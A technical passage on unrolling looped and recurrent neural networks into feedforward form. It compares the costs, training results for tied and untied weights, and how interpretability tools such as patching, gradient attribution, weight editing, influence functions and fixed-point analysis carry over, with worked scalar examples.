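Unrolling a recurrent network for $T$ steps makes it $T$ times bigger by some measures but not others. The table compares the recurrent network, run for $T$ steps, with its two unrolled forms. The repeated block has $k$ layers and $P$ parameters. Each time it runs, it performs $C$ arithmetic operations and produces $A$ numbers that are needed later to compute gradients. The table leaves out any prelude and coda, which run once in every case.

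| Quantity | Recurrent network | Tied unrolled | Untied unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | $TC$ | $TC$ | $TC$ |
| Stored parameters | $P$ | $P$ | $TP$ |
| Layers in the graph | $k$, in a cycle | $Tk$ | $Tk$ |
| Activations kept for an exact gradient | $TA$, less with checkpointing | same | same |
| Edges, if every layer feeds all later ones | $k(k-1)/2$ within one step | $Tk(Tk-1)/2$ | $Tk(Tk-1)/2$ |

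The recurrent network already applies the block $T$ times, so unrolling adds no arithmetic. It also adds no parameters while the weights stay tied, because all the copies can share one set of weights in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Ouro-2.6B take about 5.2 GB, whether the network is recurrent or unrolled with tied weights. An untied version, with separate weights for all 192 virtual layers, would have roughly 10 billion parameters and take about 20 GB. Huginn stores eight layers, and an untied version unrolled for 16 steps would store 68.

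Looping layers increases compute and memory use whether or not the network is unrolled. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares a 20-layer transformer with a version that runs the middle 16 layers eight times, for 132 virtual layers. The looped version needs 6.4 times as many operations per generated token and 6.6 times as much memory for its key-value cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens. An 80 GB accelerator can therefore process 16 sequences of 4,000 tokens at once instead of 105. An unrolled copy with tied weights has exactly the same requirements. Its weights also take the same 2.57 GB, but untying them would raise this to about 15 GB, going by the layer sizes in the paper.

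### Memory for gradients

Gradient attribution and the Jacobian lens need derivatives through the whole network, so the memory needed to compute gradients limits analysis as well as training. The simplest method stores the activations of all $T$ steps, which takes $T$ times the memory of one step.

Checkpointing needs less memory but more computation. During the forward pass, the program saves only the state at the start of each segment of $s$ steps and discards everything else. During the backward pass it takes the segments in reverse order, reruns each one from its saved state, backpropagates through it and frees the memory. If one state consists of $m$ numbers, the memory needed is about

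$$M(s) = \frac{T}{s}\,m + sA$$

Longer segments require fewer saved states but more activations in memory at once. Total memory is smallest at a segment length of $s = \sqrt{Tm/A}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $m$ is the size of the state and $A$ is the size of one step's activations. If a step's activations take as much memory as the state, then $s = \sqrt{T}$, and a run of 100 steps stores about 20 steps' worth of numbers instead of 100. In Ouro-2.6B, saving the state at the start of each of the four steps reduces the activations held at once from 192 layers' worth to 48.

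Checkpointing adds roughly one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total compute rises by about a third. Unlike truncated backpropagation, checkpointing leaves the gradient unchanged apart from rounding. Models defined by a fixed point $h^*$ can avoid storing the steps, because the derivative of $h^*$ depends only on the block's derivatives at $h^*$.

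### The graph that a tool must search

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running sum that later layers read, so a layer can influence any later layer directly. With whole layers as nodes and an edge from every earlier layer to every later one, $n$ layers have $n(n-1)/2$ edges. This is simple arithmetic, not a measurement on a particular model:

| Network | Layers | Edges |
|---|---|---|
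| Ouro-2.6B, one step | 48 | 1,128 |
| Ouro-2.6B, four steps | 192 | 18,336 |
| Huginn, 16 steps | 68 | 2,278 |
| Huginn, 32 steps | 132 | 8,646 |

Unrolling Ouro for four steps gives a graph with four times as many nodes and about 16 times as many edges. Activation patching on one node at a time therefore takes four times as many runs, and a circuit search that tests every edge takes about 16 times as many. Each run also passes through four times as many layers. If each layer is split into $q$ nodes, such as attention heads, the edge counts grow by a further factor of about $q^2$. In formal verification, a solver's running time can grow much faster than the graph.

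Because the weights are shared, one can shrink the search by treating edges as the same if they join the same physical layers and span the same number of steps. Ouro's 18,336 edges then fall into 8,040 groups, of which 1,128 lie within a step and 6,912 run from one step to a later one. This assumes that an edge does the same job at every step, which needs testing because the states passing through the shared weights differ between steps.

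### The smallest equivalent feedforward network

Unrolling produces a feedforward network that computes the right function, but a much smaller network may compute it too. In an extreme case, applying the block $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$ a thousand times gives the same output as applying it once, so 999 of the 1,000 copies are redundant. The unrolled network's size is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest equivalent network.

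For parity, depth can shrink even when size doesn't. The two-unit recurrent network needs 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits. A feedforward network can take the exclusive-or of neighbouring pairs, then of pairs of results, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, though it still computes 1,023 exclusive-ors. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a transformer can combine $n$ elements of a group by applying a single layer a number of times proportional to $\log n$. Parity is the case where the group has two elements.

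Complexity theory has a classical version of the size question. A Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps can use up to about $T$ cells of tape. Unrolling it into a circuit with a fresh copy of the whole tape for each step takes on the order of $T^2$ logic gates. Making the head's movements independent of the input first reduces this to the order of $T \log T$, because each step then needs gates only near a known position. Whether one can do much better is mostly unknown. Nobody has proved, for any specific problem solvable in polynomial time, that general circuits need more than a constant multiple of $n$ gates for inputs of length $n$.

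For some recurrent networks, though, it is easy to prove that unrolling is nearly optimal. Let the block be the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1,

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $T$ times gives a zigzag with $2^T$ straight pieces. Adding one ReLU unit to a network can put at most one new bend in each existing piece, so it can at most double their number. Any ReLU network for this function therefore needs at least $T$ units, whatever its wiring, and the unrolled network has $2T$. The depth matters as well. With a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend in total, so the network needs $2^T - 1$ units. For ten steps that is 1,023 units, against 20 in the unrolled network.

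A recurrent network can also become more accurate by running longer instead of growing. Approximation theorems for feedforward networks usually fix the error tolerance $\varepsilon$ first and then construct a network for it, so a smaller tolerance requires a new and larger network. In *A Quantifier-Reversal Approximation Paradigm for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hutter, Abadie and Bölcskei (2025) construct a single ReLU recurrent network for each polynomial in one variable. The network's size and weights are fixed, and it reaches any tolerance if it runs long enough.

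Their basic component computes $x^2$ with a state of seven units. On inputs between $-D$ and $D$, the error after step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{4}\,4^{-t}$$

The network approximates the parabola with straight pieces and halves their length at every step, which divides the error by four. Each step needs a different bending point but uses the same weights, so one unit of the state stores the bending point, and the block divides it by four each time. The shared block behaves differently at each step because this stored value is part of its input.

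For $D = 1$, nine steps are enough to bring the error down to one in a million. Hutter and colleagues show that unrolling for $T$ steps gives $T + 2$ layers, so this network has 11. The shared layer has 56 weights and biases, so nine untied copies would have 504. Reducing the error to one in a trillion takes 19 steps, with the same 56 weights and biases. For a general polynomial of degree $N$, the size of the state grows linearly with $N$. The error bound falls by a factor of four every $4\lceil \log_2 N \rceil$ steps, which is every 12 steps for degree 8.

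The unrolled network is no deeper, up to a constant factor, than the best-known feedforward construction, which also has constant width and a depth proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The piece-counting argument shows that this growth is unavoidable. On an interval of length $\delta$, the best straight-line approximation to $x^2$ has a maximum error of $\delta^2/8$. Since $U$ units give at most $2^U$ linear pieces, the maximum error on the interval from 0 to 1 is at least $4^{-U}/8$. An error of one in a million therefore requires at least nine units, and the unrolled network has 70. The recurrent form stores fewer weights and does not have to be redesigned for each tolerance. The theorem covers polynomials in one variable and assumes exact arithmetic, so we cannot use it to estimate how much recurrence saves in a trained language model.

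Storage is also one reason some recurrent networks are too large to unroll in a given brain or device, the case that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte emphasise. A recurrent circuit reuses its connections at each cycle, but unrolling it in space in a brain or a chip with physical connections means building every copy, which takes material and energy. A conventional computer can unroll a network without duplicating the weights, so this limit is much weaker for software analysis of a looped model, but it applies in full to the untied version because each copy has its own weights.

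### Tied and untied networks trained at equal compute

Since the untied network contains the tied one as a special case, sharing weights can only reduce the set of functions the network can represent. Training experiments can show how much the excluded functions matter in practice, though the results also depend on which functions training finds.

Saunshi and colleagues compared a block of $k$ layers run $T$ times with a network of $kT$ separate layers. Both need the same compute per token. On small algorithmic tasks, sharing weights reduced accuracy very little, if at all. A 12-layer transformer summed as many as 32 three-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, and a single layer run 12 times reached at least 99.6%, compared with 0.1% or less for a single layer run once. On symbolic arithmetic problems modelled on school mathematics, eight separate layers and one layer run eight times both scored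 73.2%, while one layer run once scored 24.5%.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text, with a 24-layer model of one billion parameters as the untied baseline. The last row of the table shows a partly tied model, described below.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book questions | Open-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
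| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers × 3 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 layers × 4 | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 layers × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, pushed towards 4 × 6 | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The models' perplexity and their scores on closed-book questions, which test recall of facts, got steadily worse as they shared more weights. Every looped model beat the baseline on the reasoning primitives, which are short puzzles such as following a chain of variable assignments. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that many reasoning problems need depth but not many distinct parameters, and that looping biases a model towards reasoning.

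The model in the last row kept 24 separate sets of weights, but its training penalised differences between corresponding layers in successive groups of four. After training, the corresponding weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. This model matched the baseline's perplexity and scored higher on every group of tasks. The baseline's weights were unconstrained, so it could have represented the same solution. Its lower scores therefore come from the solution training found rather than from a limit of the architecture. However, the scores are somewhat noisy. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the reasoning-primitive score fell to 42.5, below the baseline.

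Schwethelm and colleagues measured the cost of sharing more systematically, with 116 training runs over six compute budgets. All their models had 20 virtual layers, of which two formed the prelude and two the coda. The other 16 were separate layers in the baseline, and in the looped models they came from a block of eight, four or two layers run two, four or eight times. A small layer for input injection added at most 6.7% to the compute per token, and the comparison took it into account. They fitted one formula to all the runs, in which a looped model has the effective number of parameters

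$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + T^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters used once and $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the loop. If $\varphi = 1$, repeating a block helps as much as adding a separate one, and if $\varphi = 0$, repeating it doesn't help at all. The fit gave $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four steps performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

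At each model's best size for the budget, the loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats per token higher than the baseline's with two steps, 0.05 to 0.08 higher with four and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. One pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest budget in the sweep still differed by 0.061 nats at four steps. Saunshi and colleagues' perplexities correspond to larger gaps, from 0.07 nats with two steps to 0.17 with six. Their models in the table had no separate prelude or coda, and a version with separate outer layers had a smaller gap of 0.05 nats. The two studies used different data, so their gaps are only roughly comparable, but in both the gap grew with the amount of sharing.

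The studies disagree about reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems or reasoning primitives, and call the question unresolved. Their models may have been too small to show a difference. Saunshi and colleagues' baseline used about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is roughly 70 times the largest budget in the sweep and four times that of the larger pair. The finding that sharing weights raises perplexity is well supported, but the evidence that it helps reasoning comes mainly from one study's models.

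The value of $\varphi$ also depends on the training method and the architecture. Truncating backpropagation to the last half of the steps lowered $\varphi$ from 0.45 to 0.38 on the four smaller budgets. Loss at a fixed budget still improved, because the saved compute was used to train on more tokens. Widening the connection between steps to two parallel streams raised $\varphi$ to 0.65, though the baseline did not get the corresponding change. Part of the measured disadvantage of sharing weights therefore comes from training the loops poorly rather than from the functions that sharing excludes.

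Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta trained looped models of up to a billion parameters with up to 32 steps (*How to Loop Your Transformer*, October 2026). Most of their comparisons hold the number of stored parameters fixed, so the looped models use more compute per token. In those comparisons, looping improved prediction with diminishing returns, and at 32 steps some small models got worse or became unstable. The group then loosened the weight sharing slightly by giving each step its own low-rank correction, a small matrix product added to each shared matrix. At 300 million parameters, this increased the parameter count by 1.1 to 4.3%. The corrections barely helped with two steps but clearly helped with four and eight, which suggests that exact sharing becomes more restrictive as the number of steps grows.

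To compare models at similar training compute, Ekbote and colleagues trained a model with twice as many separate layers, which had 51.4% more parameters. It predicted text better than the looped models with corrections, which agrees with the two earlier studies on perplexity. They also report that looped models beat ordinary ones on six of eight reasoning and question-answering tasks at the largest training budget. Those models had the same stored size, so the looped ones used about twice the compute per token, and the result shows a benefit of extra depth rather than an advantage of tied layers over untied ones. Their finding that two-step models can need less training compute to reach a given level of prediction doesn't show such an advantage either. At each size, they compared a two-step model with an ordinary one trained on twice as many tokens, which tests whether adding a second step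 helps more than doubling the training data.

In *Tying the Loop*, Jaggi (2026) found that sharing attention weights across layers raised the loss much more than sharing routers. The experiment used mixture-of-experts transformers, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. In a 32-layer model, Jaggi replaced the 28 middle layers with a block of two layers run 14 times, which left the active compute per token unchanged. Sharing experts, attention and routers in this way raised the loss by 0.121. Giving each layer its own router again reduced the increase only to 0.116, although the layers then chose the same top expert in 16% of cases instead of 79%. Also giving each layer its own attention, which moves information between tokens, halved the increase to 0.058. The model was small and trained for only 10,000 steps.

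Weight sharing restricts which functions a network can compute only when its width is fixed. A wider state can hold a clock, as in Hutter and colleagues' network, or a separate part for each layer, as in Bai and colleagues' construction. One shared block can then imitate a sequence of different blocks. The trained models in these comparisons had either no extra width to compensate for sharing or only as much as the compute budget allowed.

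## Which tools carry over in principle

The unrolled network is a feedforward network, so any tool that accepts an arbitrary acyclic graph can run on it. Whether the result also holds for the original recurrent network depends on what the tool takes as input. The equivalence proof covers outputs and internal states for $T$ steps, but not changes to the weights or anything that happens after step $T$.

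### Tools that use only the input-output function

Some tools only feed inputs to a network and observe its outputs. These include benchmark tests, searches for inputs that cause errors, and attribution methods that delete parts of the input to see how the output changes. Such tools give the same results on any two networks that compute the same function.

Gradients with respect to the input also carry over exactly, because a function's derivative doesn't depend on how the function is written, even though software computes it by working backwards through the layers. In the scalar example, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs $(1, -0.2, 0.4)$, the derivatives of the output with respect to the three inputs are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in both the recurrent and unrolled versions. Attribution methods that average such gradients along a path therefore carry over exactly too.

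Formal verification checks whether a property holds for every input in a set. This depends only on the function the network computes, so a correct proof for the unrolled network also holds for the recurrent network run for $T$ steps. However, a verifier computes its bounds from the graph, and these can be tighter for one graph than for another graph of the same function. The verifier may therefore succeed on one and run out of time on the other.

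Tools in this group cannot show how a network computes its function. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to report the running parity of a bit string, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of small sets of hidden units from a run on one string into a run on another, looking for the smallest set that made the network answer according to the first string more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. No accuracy test could have detected this difference. A recurrent network and its unrolled version cannot differ in this way, because their internal states match as well as their outputs.

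### Tools that use activations and the graph

The induction proof covers every quantity inside the block, so tools that read or replace activations work on the unrolled network, with each virtual layer treated as a separate layer. To report a finding about an unrolled transformer, researchers must specify the step as well as what they would specify for an ordinary transformer, such as the layer and attention head.

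Activation patching carries over exactly. In the scalar example, replacing the state after step 1, which is 1, with 0 in the unrolled network makes the next state $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2) = 0$ and lowers the output from 0.55 to 0.4. Pausing the recurrent network after step 1, overwriting its state and letting it continue gives the same result. Patching changes no weights, so it doesn't matter whether the copies are tied.

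Reports of such experiments need more care, though. "Removing head 7 of layer 3" describes one experiment in an ordinary network, but in Ouro it could describe any of 15, because the head can be removed at one or more of the four steps. A circuit search on the unrolled graph may include the head at step 2 and exclude it at step 3. That result is legitimate, but it describes how the head is used at particular steps, not the head as a physical component.

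Tools with trained parts require a similar choice. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the states of one virtual layer, or pool the states that a physical layer produces at all steps. The proof guarantees that a dictionary trained on step 1 of the recurrent network fits copy 1 of the unrolled network equally well, but it gives no reason to expect that the dictionary fits step 4. The logit lens assumes that the output matrix can decode intermediate states, which depends on the trained weights and is unaffected by unrolling.

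Some tools run correctly on an unrolled network but return results that are easy to misread. One common test skips a layer and checks whether the output changes, and another measures how similar successive layers' states are. In an ordinary network, if skipping a layer does no harm, the layer probably contributes little. But once a looped network has reached a fixed point, skipping a step changes nothing, however much the same weights contributed earlier. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this as a proposition and adds that the block's derivatives and any dictionary features must also be the same at every step after the state settles.

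Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small looped transformers to perfect accuracy at the training lengths, but accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough of the longer inputs for a skipping test, skipping a single step preserved every correct answer. The test therefore could not distinguish models that generalised well from models that did not. They recommend measuring the steps before the state settles, where the models differ.

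### The gradient of a shared weight

Tools that use parameters need more than relabelled layers. To see why, let $F(W_1, \dots, W_T)$ be the loss of the untied network as a function of all its copies' weights. The tied network has the loss $L(W) = F(W, \dots, W)$. A small change in $W$ changes every argument of $F$ at once, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{dL}{dW} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial F}{\partial W_t}$$

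with each derivative taken at $W_1 = \dots = W_T = W$. The gradient for a shared weight is the sum of the gradients for its copies. Rumelhart and colleagues' rule for adding up the copies' weight changes follows from this formula. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, write out the version for looped transformers, in which each copy's term is itself a sum over tokens.

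In the scalar example, let the three copies have weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and treat the output itself as the loss. The starting state is 0, so $w_1$ multiplies zero and drops out. As long as the ReLUs stay active, the output is

$$F = w_3\,(w_2 - 0.2) + 0.4$$

Its derivatives at 0.5 are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_1} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_2} = w_3 = 0.5, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_3} = w_2 - 0.2 = 0.3$$

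and they add up to 0.8. With a single shared weight, the output is $w^2 - 0.2w + 0.4$, whose derivative $2w - 0.2$ is also 0.8 at $w = 0.5$.

If the copies are free to differ, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives them weights of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.47, and the states become 1, 0.25 and 0.5175. No single weight produces these states, so the untied network is no longer the unrolled form of any recurrent network with this one-unit block. There is also no obvious way to add a fourth step, because the fourth copy could use any of the three weights. Tied training lowers the shared weight by 0.08 to 0.42, and the network is still recurrent.

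The copies' gradients can also cancel when they are summed. With a shared weight of $-0.5$ and inputs $(1, 1, 1)$, the states are 1, 0.5 and 0.75. The copies' gradients are 0, $-0.5$ and 0.5, so the shared weight has a gradient of zero. A tool that ranks weights by the size of their gradients would rate this weight as unimportant, even though changing only the second or only the third copy would change the output.

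The second derivatives follow a similar rule with a double sum:

$$\frac{d^2L}{dW^2} = \sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial W_s\,\partial W_t}$$

In the original example, every copy's own second derivative is zero. The only nonzero terms are the two that pair $w_2$ with $w_3$, each equal to 1. They sum to 2, the second derivative of $w^2 - 0.2w + 0.4$. A method that examined each copy separately would find no curvature.

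### Weight editing and pruning

Weight editing usually has two stages. The researcher first locates the layer that matters for some output, often by patching activations, and then changes that layer's weights. In a looped network, the researcher can locate a single step, but changing its weights changes them for every step.

Suppose we want to raise the output of the scalar example from 0.55 to 0.6. Changing only the third copy's weight, to about 0.667, does this. Setting the shared weight to that value raises the output to 0.711, because the second step now uses it too. The shared weight should instead be about 0.558, the positive solution of $w^2 - 0.2w + 0.4 = 0.6$. Anyone editing the tied network therefore has to calculate the effect through all steps at once and accept that the intermediate state also changes, here from 0.3 to 0.358.

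Zhang and colleagues connect this to a finding by Hase and colleagues that ordinary transformers show a surprising mismatch between where a fact appears to be located and where editing works. Tied weights build this mismatch into the architecture, because every step uses the same weights, so a location in the weights doesn't identify a step in the computation. Zhang and colleagues also report measuring how the effect of a weight change spreads across the steps. They limit their own claims about location to activations.

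One way to make an edit more selective is to give a single step its own low-rank correction, like those that Ekbote and colleagues trained. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, a rank-one correction adds 4,096 numbers, compared with 4.2 million for a separate matrix. The edited network still unrolls exactly, but if it runs for more steps, someone has to decide which version of the block those steps use.

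The other way keeps the weights tied and relies on differences between the states. A rank-one edit adds $u v^\top$ to a matrix, so when the matrix receives the input $a_t$ at step $t$, the edit adds $u\,(v \cdot a_t)$ to the result. If $v$ is orthogonal to the inputs at all steps but one, the edit acts only at that step, even though all steps share it. The orthogonality must hold for the inputs that occur in the edited network, and for every prompt that the edit should leave alone. An edit can't single out one step once the state has settled at a fixed point, because the matrix then receives the same input at each step.

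Pruning removes weights that seem unnecessary, and the effects of removing a weight from single copies don't add up to the effect of removing the shared weight. Deleting the recurrent weight from the second copy of the scalar example lowers the output by 0.15. Deleting it from the third copy also lowers it by 0.15, and deleting it from both has the same effect as deleting it from either. A second-order estimate for the shared weight gets this right:

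$$-0.5 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = -0.15$$

Without the terms that pair different copies, the estimate would be $-0.4$.

Deleting one physical layer from Ouro-2.6B would remove four of its 192 virtual layers and reduce both storage and computation. Skipping that layer at a single step would reduce computation but not storage, because the other three steps still use its weights. A pruning score computed for one virtual layer is useful for deciding whether to skip a layer at one step, but it can mislead when deciding whether to delete the physical layer.

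### Influence functions and curvature

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. TracIn, one of the simpler methods, multiplies the loss gradients of a training example and a test example and sums the results over checkpoints saved during training. With shared weights, each gradient is a sum over steps, so the product pairs every step of the training example's computation with every step of the test example's. Kaissis and colleagues use this pairing to split TracIn exactly by step.

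Running TracIn on the untied unrolled network gives a different number, because it compares each copy's gradient only with the gradient of the same copy. For the example with copy gradients 0, 0.5 and 0.3, the influence of the example on itself is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ with tied weights and $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$ with untied ones, before multiplying by the learning rate. For a model trained with tied weights, 0.64 is correct, since 0.34 describes a different training run in which the copies could move independently.

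Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had slightly more weight in training:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,g(z')^\top H^{-1} g(z)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on one example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The derivation assumes that training has converged, so the gradient of the total loss is zero. In a converged looped model, the copies' gradients add up to zero, but an individual copy's gradient need not be zero. The assumption can therefore hold for the tied network and fail for the untied one, even though they compute the same function.

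For the tied network, the formula applies with the summed gradients and the double sum for $H$. The gradients on either side of $H^{-1}$ still split by step, but $H^{-1}$ mixes all the steps, so each term depends on the whole computation. Partly for this reason, Kaissis and colleagues chose TracIn. They saw no clear way to derive an equally interpretable split for influence functions.

Large models also need an approximation to $H$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces that part with the Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC usually approximates the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a substitute for $H$ built from first derivatives of the network's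 outputs. It also ignores interactions between layers, so on an untied unrolled network it discards every term that pairs one step with another.

Martens, Ba and Johnson (2018), in *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted the method to networks recurrent in time. They modelled the gradient contributions of different time steps as a chain, in which each contribution is a linear function of its neighbour plus Gaussian noise. This let them sum the cross-terms and compute the inverse in closed form. Their method trained several recurrent networks significantly better than standard optimisers such as Adam. That is good evidence that the approximation helps optimisation, but it doesn't show whether the approximation gives accurate influence scores.

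*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) treats weight sharing more generally and distinguishes two approximations. K-FAC-expand treats each use of a weight as if it came from a separate training example. K-FAC-reduce first averages the inputs and sums the output gradients over all uses. Each is exact for deep linear networks under certain conditions. K-FAC-expand requires a loss with a separate term for each position that shares the weights, as in translation, while K-FAC-reduce requires the network to combine the positions before the loss, as average pooling does.

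Eschenhagen and colleagues note that their framework also covers weights used several times in one forward pass, but they focus on sharing across positions such as words or image patches. In a loop each use feeds the next, and the scalar example shows that neither approximation need be exact there. For a squared-error loss, the exact Gauss–Newton value is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The recurrent weight receives the inputs 0, 1 and 0.3, and the corresponding output gradients are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Expand gives

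$$\frac{0^2 + 1^2 + 0.3^2}{3} \times (0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2) \approx 0.48$$

and reduce gives

$$\left(\frac{0 + 1 + 0.3}{3}\right)^2 \times (0.25 + 0.5 + 1)^2 \approx 0.58$$

Treating the copies as separate layers and adding their exact values gives 0.34. One example isn't enough to rank the methods, but it shows that the choice of method affects the result even when every derivative is correct.

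### Fixed points and long-run behaviour

Some questions about recurrent networks concern what happens if they keep running, such as whether the state settles, how many states it can settle into, and whether it returns after a disturbance. An unrolled graph with $T$ copies of the block ends at step $T$, so these questions have no answer within it. If the copies have tied weights, one can run the block for more steps, but that means going back to the recurrent network.

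The standard method for such questions is fixed-point analysis, which works directly on the shared block $f$. The first step is to hold the input constant and search for states that barely change, by minimising

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|h - f(h, x)\|^2$$

where $N$ is the number of state units. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes repeating this search from many starting states, sampled from those the trained network visits, so that it finds points relevant to the task. Where $q$ is zero, the state is a fixed point. Where $q$ is small but not zero, it is a slow point, and the state drifts away gradually.

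The second step is to replace the block near each such point with a linear map. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the state at $h^*$, a small deviation $\delta$ evolves approximately as

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_{t+k} \approx J^k\,\delta_t$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ then describe how deviations change over many steps. Deviations along a direction decay if its eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 and grow if the magnitude is above 1. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, they persist, so the network can use that direction as memory. This analysis requires applying the same $J$ repeatedly. In a feedforward network with different weights in each layer, one can multiply the layers' derivative matrices, but the product describes only those layers.

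The two-unit parity network is small enough to analyse by hand. With no further ones in the input, its block maps $(a, b)$ to

$$(\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b - 1))$$

Every state $(a, 0)$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line segment. The end at $a = 0$ represents an even count and the end at $a = 1$ an odd one. Between the ends,

$$J = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

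with eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 1 explains how the network remembers its answer through any number of zeros. It also reveals a weakness, because a small error that moves the state from 1 to 0.9 will never correct itself. An unrolled network of three steps would show the state staying constant for three steps, and leave open what happens on the fourth.

A segment like this, to which nearby states return, is a line attractor. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies linearising, doesn't quite cover it. As *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains, under this theorem a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a hyperbolic fixed point. In discrete time, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, but fixed points on a line always have one that does.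 The parity analysis is still valid, because a ReLU network is exactly linear within each region. For other networks, the analyst has to compare the linear prediction with the actual dynamics.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) accepts a slow point only if the state's drift there is much smaller than the linear response to the deviations of interest, because a larger drift would obscure the effect that the eigenvalues are meant to describe. The search can also miss fixed points. In a ReLU network, solving a linear system for each linear region finds all of them, but a network of 100 units can have $2^{100}$ regions. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that if the recurrent weight matrix of a network with $N$ units has rank $R$, the number of systems grows only as $N^R$, which is on the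 order of 10,000 for 100 units and rank 2.

Holding the input constant is artificial for a network that reads a new word at every step. It suits recurrence in depth better, because a looped transformer processes the same prompt in every loop. Blayney and colleagues have measured fixed points in two such models, Ouro and Huginn. But a fixed point that a model would reach only after 50 steps does little to explain its output when it stops after four, so the unrolled graph is the right object to study for that output.

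### Measures of physical causal structure

Unrolling also changes measures that depend on how a system's parts physically affect one another. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly how much of a system's power over its own past and future states is lost when the system is cut in the least damaging way. It is zero for a purely feedforward system. Tononi, who proposed the theory, and Koch accept in *Consciousness* (2014) that a recurrent network can have integrated information while a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour has none. In an exact pair constructed by He and colleagues, a recurrent network has 0.28 bits and a feedforward chain has zero, but their outputs after two updates follow the same probabilities. Doerig and colleagues (2019) turned such pairs into the "unfolding argument". Experiments on consciousness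 rely on what subjects report or do, which would be the same for both systems, so in their view no experiment could support a theory in which only one of them is conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a continuing debate with practical, methodological and philosophical objections. The main reply, from Tsuchiya and colleagues among others, is that input-output behaviour is not the only admissible evidence. Internal recordings can tell the two systems apart, and for the pair built by He and colleagues, recording one interior unit for about 17 trials gives expected odds of 20 to 1. But identifying the circuit doesn't establish whether it is conscious, so the reply still needs an independent reason to link the circuit to consciousness.

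### Classification of the tools

The table assumes a fixed number of steps and the same starting state in both networks.

| Tool | What it takes as input | Status on the unrolled network | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, input gradients | Input-output function | Carries over exactly | The functions are equal |
| Formal verification | Function, through its graph | Proofs carry over for $T$ steps | The property concerns the function, but the graph affects bounds and running time |
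| Lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders | Activations | Carry over with virtual layers as units | The states are equal, but a map fitted at one step may not suit another |
| Activation patching, circuit discovery | Activations and graph | Carry over with virtual layers as units | Each result concerns a component at a particular step |
| Layer skipping, similarity between layers | Activations and graph | Run, but can mislead | Results are the same for every step after the state settles |
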